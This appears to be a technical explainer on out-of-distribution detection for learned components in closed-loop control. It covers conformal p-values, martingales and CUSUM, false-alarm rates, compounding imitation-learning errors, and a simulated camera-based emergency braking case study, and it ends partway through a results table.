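# Out-of-distribution detection for neural components in closed-loop control systems

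## Control loops with learned components, and how a novelty detector works

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. A neural network returns an answer for every input of the right size, even an unfamiliar one. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) point out in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that typical networks cannot estimate whether an input is familiar. Designers therefore add a separate detector that raises an alarm when the inputs look unfamiliar, so that a person or a fallback controller (a simpler or safer controller kept in reserve) can take over. Much of the research on such detectors concerns image classifiers, which receive one picture at a time and return a label. Cars, aircraft and robots pose a different problem because the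 network's output helps determine what the sensors measure next.

### The control loop

Control engineers describe an automatically controlled machine as a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, a controller chooses an action, the physical system responds, and the sensors measure again. The loop is closed when the controller's actions affect what the sensors measure next. A learned component is a neural network that performs part of this loop, such as perception, prediction or choosing the action. In some designs, a single network maps camera images directly to steering and braking commands.

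Cai and Koutsoukos, for example, built an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A camera films the road ahead, where another car has stopped, and a neural network estimates the distance to that car from each image. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) uses the estimated distance and the car's own speed to set the braking force. The car slows, and a twentieth of a second later the camera delivers a new image in which the stopped car is slightly larger. At 90 km/h the car covers 1.25 metres between two images, and harder braking shortens that distance faster over the images that follow.

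Errors also travel around the loop. If the network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by ten metres, the controller brakes too gently, and the car ends up closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be. The next images show a situation that well-behaved training runs seldom contain, so the network's next estimates may be worse. In a photo archive, by contrast, misreading one picture doesn't affect the next one. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that relies on learned models of how it interacts with its surroundings. If the drone uses those models to fly very aggressively, it enters conditions in which they are badly wrong. Conversely, a controller that keeps its learned components in familiar conditions needs its fallback less often.

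### What counts as out of distribution

An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition is hard to apply to camera images because nobody can write down the distribution of their pixels. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, instead consider the conditions that produced the image, such as weather and scene. Their distance network was trained on simulated rain between 0 and 20 on a scale that runs to 100, so an image produced at a setting of 40 is out of distribution whatever its pixels look like. They concede that some changes in the conditions alter the image too little for any detector to find.

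The choice of reference distribution also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the training data from the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers claim the system is safe. For a network that reads traffic signs on a car for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to recognize a sign that is well represented in the data because of the way it was trained. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the first two signs but little chance of flagging the third.

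The causes are often ordinary. Hodge and colleagues list a camera that starts producing blurred images, a sensor mounting that loosens and vibrates, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

Statisticians classify such changes by which part of the data distribution changes. Write x for the input and y for the correct output. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, so the pictures look different but a given picture still corresponds to the same distance. In a label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, for instance when a network trained on evenly spread distances encounters mostly short ones. In a concept shift, P(x) stays the same while P(y|x) changes. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) note in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*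 that work on dataset shift compares two whole distributions, while OOD detection evaluates a single test example. A detector that evaluates a window (a fixed number of consecutive inputs) falls somewhere between the two.

None of these definitions mentions actions. For a control loop, it is more useful to distinguish observation shifts from dynamics shifts. An observation shift changes the sensor readings without changing the physics. The simulated rain in the braking example is an observation shift, because it is only a visual effect and the car brakes exactly as before. A dynamics shift changes how the system responds to actions, which means a change in the transition probability P(s′|s,a), where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a change in tyre friction. On a real road, rain usually causes both shifts, because it blurs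 the camera image and wets the asphalt.

The names for these two shifts vary. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an observation shift a "sensory anomaly" and a dynamics shift a "semantic anomaly", and *DEEDEE* (2025) adopts these terms. In the standard survey of the wider field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a semantic shift is a change in the labels, such as a new class of object, rather than a change in physics. The examples vary less than the names. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) contrasts sensor noise and slow sensor drift with wind and altered gravity. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes sudden changes in mass, friction or actuator strength, as well as observations that arrive a few steps late, which may look entirely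 plausible on their own.

A dynamics shift eventually affects the sensor data too. A heavily loaded car slows less under the same braking force, so the obstacle appears nearer in the camera image than it otherwise would. Each image may still be one that the training set could have contained, but the way one image follows another under a given brake command has changed.

### A per-input detector, step by step

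A per-input detector scores each input without using earlier ones. Many detectors for control loops start from conformal anomaly detection, which has four parts: a score, a calibration set, a p-value and a threshold.

The nonconformity score measures how much an input differs from the training data. It is often computed with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. After training on ordinary images, the pair rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x is the input and x̂ its reconstruction, the score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution instead of a single list, so the decoder can generate several slightly different reconstructions of the same image.

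The score can also be a distance in a network's feature space, where each image is represented by internal numbers the network computes from it. In deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), engineers train a network φ to place all training images close to a fixed centre c, and the score for an image x is ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network could learn to place every image at c, so designers restrict its architecture to prevent this. For classification tasks, Cai and colleagues can also measure the distance to the centre of the predicted class. This is not possible for a network that estimates a continuous quantity, such as distance, because it has no classes. Older scores, such as the average distance to the nearest training examples, require the detector to store the training data and search it for every new frame, which is impractical with camera images.

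Both kinds of score measure how unusual an input is, not the learned component's error. For example, a braking network may well estimate the correct distance from an image that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

A raw score has no natural scale, so a reconstruction error of 310 is high only if ordinary images usually produce lower errors. The autoencoder's training images are a poor guide to those errors because it may fit them more closely than new ones. Designers therefore hold back part of the data as a calibration set, compute the score of each of its n examples in advance, and store the sorted list. The detector needs nothing else from this set at run time.

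The p-value of a new input is then the share of calibration examples whose score is at least as high:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / n

With 999 calibration images, four of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/999, or about 0.004. Cai and Koutsoukos use this form in their 2020 paper. An exact guarantee needs a small correction, which counts the new input as one of the group:

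p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (n + 1)

In the example, this gives 5/1000. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the same logic to state the corrected formula for scores that are low for strange inputs. The correction matters mainly for very small p-values. Even an ordinary input has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n calibration examples, and its uncorrected p-value is then zero, which is below any threshold. The corrected p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), so with only 99 calibration examples, an alarm set for p-values under 0.01 will never go off.

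Finally, the designer picks a threshold ε, say 0.01, and the detector raises an alarm when p < ε. Under the conformal guarantee, an input from the training distribution triggers an alarm with probability at most ε. This is because, if the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it lands in the top one per cent is at most one per cent. The guarantee covers only false alarms and doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so a detector with a useless score still satisfies it while missing the inputs it should catch.

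The step "equally likely to take any rank" assumes exchangeability, meaning that the data are equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack also satisfy it, even though they are not independent, because dealing one ace makes another less likely. Consecutive camera frames usually violate it because each frame closely resembles the one before. Cai and Koutsoukos, in the 2022 article, shuffle their recorded images before splitting off the calibration set. This makes the recorded images exchangeable, but during a drive the detector must take images in the order they arrive.

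For this reason, a small p-value has more than one possible explanation. Cai and Koutsoukos list three: the input may be out of distribution, it may be a rare example from the training distribution, or the data may not have been drawn independently.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that a designer might have collected, but a designer has only one. If the scores in that set happen to be low, ordinary inputs will look strange by comparison, and the false alarm rate will exceed ε for as long as the set is in use. Bates and colleagues analyse this problem at length and construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, say 90 per cent, though these make the detector somewhat less sensitive.

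### Pooling evidence over time

One small p-value is weak evidence, because ordinary inputs produce them at a known rate. A long run of small p-values is much stronger evidence, and several methods can combine the p-values.

Fisher's method, the textbook way to combine p-values, sums −2 log p over the inputs and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. It requires independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent, since an unlucky set lowers them all together. Bates and colleagues prove that with three test inputs for every calibration example, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test designed to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time raises them 20.5 per cent of the time, even when every input is an independent draw from the training distribution.

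A test martingale is a different way to accumulate evidence, and the usual picture is of a gambler. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe it as the capital of someone who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives the compact definition: a sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and satisfies

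E(Mₙ₊₁ | M₁, …, Mₙ) = Mₙ

as long as the hypothesis holds. The bets are fair, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the hypothesis fails in the way that the gambler has bet on, the capital grows.

One of the bets that Vovk and colleagues use multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p at each step. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, this factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 0.6, and a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48. Twelve consecutive p-values of 0.02 turn a capital of 1 into about 110. Other bets, such as the power martingale, increase the capital much more when p-values are very small. The emergency braking detector uses a mixture that averages the power martingale over all settings of its parameter. To make the p-values independent as well as uniform, Vovk and colleagues rank each new observation against all the earlier ones and break ties at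 random. The p-values from a detector that compares every input with one fixed calibration set do not have both properties exactly.

The attraction of the martingale is a bound on false alarms over the entire run. For a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, the chance of ever reaching a level C is at most 1/C:

P(Mₙ ≥ C for some n) ≤ 1/C

Statisticians call this Ville's inequality or Doob's inequality. If a gambler who stops on reaching C had a probability above 1/C of getting there, the gambler's average final capital would exceed the initial 1, which fair bets do not allow. An alarm at C = 100 therefore has at most a one per cent chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the system runs, whereas the threshold ε of a per-input detector limits only the chance of a false alarm at each input. The guarantee again requires exchangeability, which *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) names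 as the assumption behind all conformal martingales.

The method raises alarms late after long stretches of normal operation, because the gambler keeps losing small amounts while nothing is wrong. Vovk and colleagues note that this decline in capital is inevitable. If the capital has fallen to 0.001 when a fault appears, it must grow a hundred-thousandfold to reach 100.

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, removes this handicap. It keeps a running total of excess scores and never lets the total fall below zero:

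S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + score_t − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ, and usually resets the total to zero afterwards. The allowance δ should be above the average score in normal operation, so that the total falls back towards zero, and below the average score after a shift, so that the total rises. With δ = 2 and τ = 6, the scores 1, 3, 1, 4, 5, 4 produce the totals 0, 1, 0, 2, 5, 7, and the sixth input triggers the alarm. An isolated score of 7 in a series of ones raises the total to 5, which then falls by one at each step without triggering an alarm.

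The CUSUM recursion can be applied to the martingale. If the score is the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's capital changes, and δ is zero, the recursion measures how far the capital has risen, on a log scale, above its lowest point so far, so losses before that point no longer count. *Testing randomness* (2019) mentions the common interpretation of CUSUM as a sequential test that restarts repeatedly.

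This approach has a weaker guarantee. In the martingale version, with an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor c from some earlier point, Vovk and colleagues show that the average time to the first false alarm is at least c observations. At 20 images a second, c = 100 guarantees an average of only five seconds, so a usable detector needs a far larger c, which slows its reaction to real faults. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that conformal martingales can react slowly whether the designer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm or sets a minimum average time between false alarms. When engineers feed some other score into the recursion, such as a raw reconstruction error, the bound no longer applies and they have to tune δ and τ on recorded data.

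### Measures of performance

The true positive rate is the share of OOD cases in which the detector raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution cases in which it does. A case may be one input, one window or one episode (a complete run, such as a single braking manoeuvre), and the same detector can have very different rates depending on which is counted. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety requirement specify the false positive rate at a given true positive rate.

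The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution case, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

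Detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the first alarm. Researchers often count it in frames, but a frame count is hard to interpret without the frame rate and the speed of the machine. At 20 frames a second, a delay of 20 frames lasts one second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres.

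## Why judging each input alone raises false alarms

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) warn that a detector that tests one input at a time can raise enough false alarms to interfere with the system it protects. These false alarms have several causes, each needing a different remedy: the detector repeats its test many times a minute, consecutive inputs resemble one another, the controller's own mistakes take the system into unfamiliar states, and many unfamiliar inputs do no harm.

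### A small error rate, repeated

Suppose a per-input detector raises false alarms at the highest rate its guarantee allows, ε = 0.01. At 20 images a second it performs 1,200 tests a minute, so it raises 12 false alarms a minute on average. A simulated braking run in Cai and Koutsoukos's 2022 article takes seven seconds, or 140 images. If the images were independent, the chance of completing such a run without a false alarm would be 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 0.24, so about 76 per cent of ordinary runs would set off the alarm at least once.

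Whether to act on such an alarm depends on how common real shifts are. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is truly out of distribution and the detector always catches it. In 1,000 episodes, the detector correctly flags that one but also raises an alarm in about 754 of the 999 ordinary episodes. Only about 0.13 per cent of the episodes with an alarm are therefore out of distribution.

A test set with a high share of out-of-distribution episodes can hide this problem. Cai and Koutsoukos evaluated their detectors on 200 episodes, of which 92 contained out-of-distribution images. With that mixture, the hypothetical detector above would be right in 53 per cent of the episodes in which it raised an alarm, although its error rates are unchanged.

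A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it needs a lot of calibration data. To limit false alarms to one ordinary episode in 100, ε has to fall to about 0.00007, and even then only one alarmed episode in eleven would be genuine. With corrected p-values, a detector at that threshold can raise an alarm only if it has nearly 14,000 calibration images, and Cai and Koutsoukos had 2,040. Their uncorrected formula would still raise false alarms in about 6 per cent of ordinary episodes, even if only an image that scored above all 2,040 calibration images could trigger one. This is because, if the images are independent, the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of the 2,040 calibration images or the episode's 140.

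*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested fifteen detectors on simulated robots and games, with the threshold for most of them set at the 95th percentile of scores from fault-free runs. On new fault-free runs, fourteen of the fifteen raised an alarm in about 5 per cent of steps, close to what the arithmetic above predicts. At that rate, an episode of 500 steps has about 25 false alarms and an episode of 1,000 has about 50.

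Those fourteen include detectors that use several inputs at once, so using more than one input does not by itself reduce false alarms at a threshold chosen in this way. The difference appears when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps. An autoencoder that judged each state alone then had a false positive rate of 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a detector that predicted the next state from the present state and action, and 13 per cent for the researchers' own detector, which also averages its scores over 20 steps. A CUSUM on the raw state values had a rate of 51 per cent, so accumulating evidence did not always help. These averages cover only four kinds of simulated fault and come from the developers of the best detector.

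### Alarms that come in runs

The 76 per cent figure assumes independent images, but camera images are far from independent. Cai and Koutsoukos describe an ordinary braking run in which the car passes a speed limit sign that the variational autoencoder reconstructs badly. The p-values drop while the sign is in view and rise again afterwards.

Correlation leaves the expected number of false alarms at 1.4 per episode of 140 images but makes them cluster. If they come in runs of ten, there is about one run for every seven episodes, and only about 13 per cent of ordinary episodes contain an alarm. If one episode in 1,000 is out of distribution, so are just under 1 per cent of the episodes with an alarm, compared with 0.13 per cent when false alarms are independent. An operator would still learn to ignore the alarm.

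The remaining false alarms are also harder to filter out. A designer might ignore isolated alarms and respond only to three in a row. If inputs were independent, any given three would all raise false alarms about once in a million times. But a sign that stays in view for half a second appears in ten consecutive frames, so the false alarms it causes easily pass this filter.

Averaging the scores over a window suffers from the same weakness, and the variance of the average shows by how much. Suppose each score has variance σ² and two scores k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. The average of n consecutive scores then has variance

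(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent scores, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is σ²/n. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.9, the sum is 5.05 and the bracket is 11.1, so the average of these 20 scores is as variable as the average of about 1.8 independent scores (20/11.1). To match 20 independent scores, the detector would have to average the scores of about 370 images, which takes more than 18 seconds at 20 images a second, but the whole braking run takes only seven seconds.

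A designer who overlooks the correlation will also set the threshold too low. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the designer chooses a threshold that the average of 20 independent scores would exceed 1 per cent of the time. Because the scores are correlated, the standard deviation of their average is 3.3 times what the designer assumed, and the average exceeds the threshold 24 per cent of the time.

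The value 0.9 is illustrative. In the braking system, Cai and Koutsoukos found that the average absolute correlation between nonconformity scores fell below 0.1 for images more than nine steps apart. If the correlation decays geometrically, ρ is about 0.8, and ten consecutive scores provide a little less evidence than two independent ones.

Averaging can still help, because part of each score is noise that changes from step to step. In the simulated-robot tests with faults of medium severity, a 20-step average raised the AUROC of the researchers' detector from 0.929 to 0.969, but it also lengthened the mean detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

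Some correlations last for an entire trip. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* points out that engineers train a perception network on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, while a single trip usually has only one kind of weather. Suppose that fog makes up 1 per cent of the training images and produces the highest nonconformity scores. A detector with ε = 0.01 may then raise an alarm in nearly every frame of a foggy trip and still satisfy its guarantee, because it raises none on the other 99 trips out of every 100. Averaging over a window shorter than the trip would not remove these alarms.

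### Feedback from the controller's own errors

A controller can also encounter inputs unlike its training data even when the weather, the sensors and the machine stay the same. The best-known analysis concerns imitation learning, in which engineers train a network to copy an expert from recordings. The recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes the expert seldom makes, so one error can lead to another, as in the braking example.

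Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Let T be the number of steps, and let η be the average probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in states that the expert visits. Let J be the expected total cost of a run, π the network and π* the expert. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

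J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²η

Until the network makes its first mistake, it visits only states that the expert would visit, so its chance of making any mistake during the run is at most Tη. After that mistake it may reach any state, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²η, so doubling the length of the run may quadruple the added cost.

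Ross and colleagues cite an example, published by Kääriäinen in 2006, in which a predictor learns to continue a sequence from the correct previous item but receives its own previous output at run time. A mistake then makes the following items wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.001 and 140 steps, the formula gives an average of about nine wrong items, compared with 0.14 if the predictor always received the correct previous item.

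The extra cost can grow with the square of T only if mistakes are hard to undo. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTη, where η is now the error rate in the states that the network itself visits. This bound grows only in proportion to T if u stays small as T grows. To lower η, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network controls the system, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the engineers add these examples to the training set and retrain the network.

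Later papers differ on how often the worst case applies. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can interact with the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtain linear growth from recordings alone by assuming that the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, the network can represent the expert exactly, one set of parameters serves all time steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss. If the network instead learns a separate rule for each time step, their bound is also quadratic. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, once they adjusted the reward for task length, the copies did not fall further behind the expert as the task became longer.

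The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. Errors do not grow this way if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends exploratory data for the same reason, and also recommends having the network commit to several actions at a time.

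These theorems are about task performance, not alarms, but they explain why a controller may produce unfamiliar inputs in a run with no external fault. Whether those inputs cause false alarms depends on the reference data. If engineers calibrate the detector on recordings of a human driver, a network that holds a slightly different position in the lane may look unfamiliar on every trip. Calibrating on runs of the finished controller avoids this. In the simulated-robot tests, the researchers collected all the calibration data with the same frozen policies they later tested, and the detectors raised alarms on new fault-free runs at almost exactly the planned rate, so feedback did not noticeably increase false alarms.

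This remedy has two drawbacks. Engineers have to collect new calibration data whenever they retrain the controller. And if the controller regularly drifts into dangerous states, the detector will treat those states as normal.

### Brief phases of normal operation

Start-up, a hard turn or a robot's foot striking the ground can look unusual simply because they take up little of the recorded time. If hard turns make up 1 per cent of the calibration frames and score higher than all other frames, a detector calibrated to a false alarm rate of ε = 0.01 may raise an alarm on every hard turn and still meet that rate overall.

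In the simulated-robot tests, the researchers took runs without any fault and pretended that a fault had begun one third of the way through. Eight of the fifteen detectors gave significantly different scores before and after this imaginary fault, because their scores drift during a run. A prediction model, for instance, tends to make larger errors late in a run or when a robot touches the ground.

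One remedy is to compare each score with the normal scores for the same moment of the task. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the detector subtracts the average fault-free score at each time step and divides by the standard deviation at that step. Compared with using a single average and standard deviation for the whole run, this shortened the detection delay by 16 steps and raised the AUROC by 0.009. This method works because every run starts from a similar state and follows a similar course. A car in traffic may reach a junction after ten seconds or ten minutes, so its detector would need another way to identify the phase of the drive.

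### Novelty that does no harm

Even a detector with no statistical false alarms could stop a machine too often, because many inputs are new but make no difference. Rohan Sinha and colleagues at Stanford centre *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* on this problem, arguing that roboticists should ask how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions, rather than how unfamiliar each input is or how accurate one network remains.

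Sinha and colleagues again use the example of a delivery drone. A collision is unlikely if the drone's camera network fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, but the drone may crash if the network misses a nearby tree. Both are the same kind of error, and which one matters depends only on the rest of the system, including the drone's position and speed. How long the errors last also matters. A network that misses an object in one frame may detect it in the next, but a network trained on daytime images will perform badly throughout a night flight. Sinha and colleagues therefore ask how many consecutive missed detections it takes to cause a failure. They add that learned components often make errors even in systems that extremely rarely fail.

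An unfamiliar input causes an accident only through several intermediate steps, any of which may not happen. In the braking system, an unfamiliar object at the roadside may leave the network's distance estimate unchanged. If the estimate is wrong by two metres while the stopped car is still 90 metres ahead, there is plenty of time to correct it from later images. The same error at the end of the run can cause a collision, because the controller aims to stop between one and three metres behind the other car. The section on race cars describes a demonstration with a simulated cart-pole in which unfamiliar inputs did no harm.

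Designers can remove some harmless alarms without modelling the whole system. Cai and Koutsoukos weight the reconstruction error at each pixel by how strongly that part of the image influences the network's output, so a badly reconstructed patch of sky adds little to the total. This reduces alarms caused by novelty that the network ignores, but not those caused by errors that the controller could tolerate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller designed to tolerate perception errors up to a fixed bound, and an out-of-distribution detector that predicts when the error will exceed it. An unfamiliar image then matters only if it is likely to push the error past that bound.

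The system-level argument also applies to missed failures, because a network can fail on familiar inputs, like the well-represented traffic sign mentioned earlier. A per-input detector also misses faults in which every frame looks ordinary, which the section on frozen cameras and skidding cars covers.

The argument for novelty alarms is that they can come before performance drops, while a monitor that waits for clear signs of trouble may leave too little time to respond. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated runs, the rain exceeds its training range after two seconds. The error in the estimated distance then grows to almost nine metres, and the car hits the one in front. Across their test episodes, the alarm came on average less than one second after the rain left the training range. A run usually lasts seven seconds, so an alarm three seconds into a run like this one would leave a fallback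 controller about four seconds to brake harder. Their detectors pooled several p-values, so the example supports early warnings about inputs in general, not the per-input test in particular.

Sinha and colleagues still want monitors that detect poor performance before a failure occurs, and they call estimating a network's uncertainty about its inputs an important first step that is insufficient by itself. Predicting failures also has a weakness, because designers have to foresee how the system might fail, and they worry most about the situations they did not foresee. A novelty detector does not need a list of possible failures. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many early methods for predicting failures are heuristic or impossible to verify once conditions change.

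How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds. The independent-input example has 754 false alarms for every genuine one. If every genuine case would otherwise end in an accident, and the fallback controller always prevents it, taking over at every alarm is worthwhile only when an accident is more than about 750 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover. If only one genuine case in ten would have led to an accident, the figure rises to about 7,500. Slowing down briefly or checking a second sensor may be harmless enough to justify responding to every alarm. An emergency landing is far more disruptive, and the drone also has to avoid coming down on a busy road.

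## Emergency braking by camera: pooling evidence over a short window

In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos proposed pooling several p-values to reduce false alarms. They built two detectors for the emergency braking system described earlier. One pools p-values from several reconstructions of the same image and adds up the results over time, while the other pools p-values from the most recent images. Both raised very few false alarms in simulation, though well-chosen thresholds contributed more to this than the conformal guarantee did.

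### The braking runs

The researchers used CARLA, an open-source simulator for self-driving cars. Each run starts with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 metres behind a stopped car. They trained the distance network on 8,160 images with rain settings between 0 and 20, and its estimates on test images were off by an average of 0.56 metres. In one ordinary run, the car started 97.6 metres away at 97 km/h and stopped seven seconds later, 1.98 metres short of the other car.

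The tests used 200 simulated episodes in which the rain level starts between 0 and 10 and begins to increase after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, by 0.1 to 0.5 per image. The level exceeds 20 in 92 episodes, and these count as out of distribution. The steepest possible increase ends at 60, so the tests cover only part of the simulator's range.

One of the 92 episodes ended in a collision like the one described earlier. The rain level passed 20 after two seconds, and the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, about twenty times its usual size.

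### The autoencoder detector

The first detector uses a variational autoencoder, which the researchers trained on the same 8,160 images as the distance network. For an image x, its encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each of 1,024 latent variables, the numbers from which the decoder rebuilds the picture. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where z stands for the latent variables, q(z|x) for the distribution that the encoder assigns to them, and p(z) for a fixed reference distribution, usually the standard normal. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it keeps the encoder's output close to the reference.

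For each new camera image, the detector samples N points (N = 5, 10 or 20) from the encoder's distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from each point. The detector then compares the squared error of each reconstruction with the scores of the 2,040 calibration images, which gives N p-values per image.

The detector then combines them with the power martingale. For a setting a between 0 and 1, this is the product

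M = a·p₁^(a−1) × a·p₂^(a−1) × … × a·p_N^(a−1)

If a = 0.5, each factor equals 0.5/√p, which is above 1 only when p is below 0.25. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so ten of them multiply the starting capital by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. A p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.71. One p-value of 0.01 and nine of 0.5 multiply the capital by 5 × 0.71⁹, or about 0.22, so a single strange value among the ten is not enough to raise the martingale.

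The best choice of a depends on how small the p-values are, which nobody knows in advance. The mixture avoids this choice by averaging the product over all values of a. It comes to about 184 million in the first example and 0.4 in the second. Because the numbers become so large, Cai and Koutsoukos use the logarithm. For ten p-values of 0.01, the natural logarithm is about 19.

Finally, a CUSUM accumulates these logarithms from one image to the next. In one tested setting with N = 10, it subtracts δ = 6 at each image and raises an alarm when the total exceeds τ = 156. If every image gives ten p-values of 0.01, the total grows by 13 per image and passes the threshold after about twelve images, or 0.6 seconds. A disturbance of the same strength that lasts only ten images brings the total to 130, which is too low to raise an alarm.

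This tolerance matters for brief disturbances such as the speed limit sign mentioned earlier, which raised the martingale only until the car passed it.

The CUSUM is essential because all N reconstructions come from one image. They average out the randomness of the autoencoder's sampling but add no new evidence about the road. Suppose an ordinary image is harder to reconstruct than 99 per cent of the calibration images, and its reconstructions differ little from one another. All ten p-values will then be close to 0.01, and the martingale will reach about 184 million. One ordinary image in a hundred is this hard to reconstruct, whereas ten independent p-values that small would almost never occur together.

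In 2020 the researchers argued that the N p-values from an ordinary image are independent and uniform, as a martingale requires. Cai and Koutsoukos correct this claim in the 2022 article, because the reconstructions are samples around one image rather than new draws from the training distribution. They also report that the martingale's values for ordinary and rainy images overlap by about 32 per cent, so a threshold on the martingale alone would cause many false alarms. Adding the CUSUM almost eliminated false alarms.

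### The deep SVDD detector

An autoencoder learns to rebuild images, and its use as a detector depends on the assumption that unfamiliar images come out worse. Deep SVDD trains a network φ directly for the detection task. With training images x₁ to xₙ, a centre c and layer weights W₁ to W_L, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term pulls the training images towards the centre, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty. If the layers had bias terms (constants added to their outputs), training could set all the weights to zero and the network would return c for every image. The researchers therefore leave out bias terms and avoid activation functions with bounded output. They first train the network as part of an ordinary autoencoder, then fix c at its average output for the training images and train it further on the new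 objective.

At run time, the detector computes one score and one p-value for each image. Deep SVDD cannot generate variations of an image, so the detector instead pools the p-values from a sliding window of the latest N images. It computes the same mixture as before and raises an alarm when the mixture's logarithm exceeds τ. It doesn't need CUSUM because the window already covers several moments.

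The mixture has a simpler form than the integral suggests. If L is the sum of −ln p over the window, then

M = ∫₀¹ aᴺ e^((1−a)L) da

which depends on the p-values only through L and always grows with it. For a fixed window size, an alarm on the martingale is therefore equivalent to an alarm on the product of the p-values, the quantity behind Fisher's method. The detector also loses the martingale's protection against false alarms over an entire run, because that protection applies to a gambler who keeps all past gains and losses, whereas a sliding window discards the old ones.

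### What the tests found

With the settings in the 2020 tables, both detectors caught all 92 rainy episodes. The delay starts when the rain exceeds 20.

| Detector | N | Settings | False alarms in 108 ordinary episodes | Mean delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
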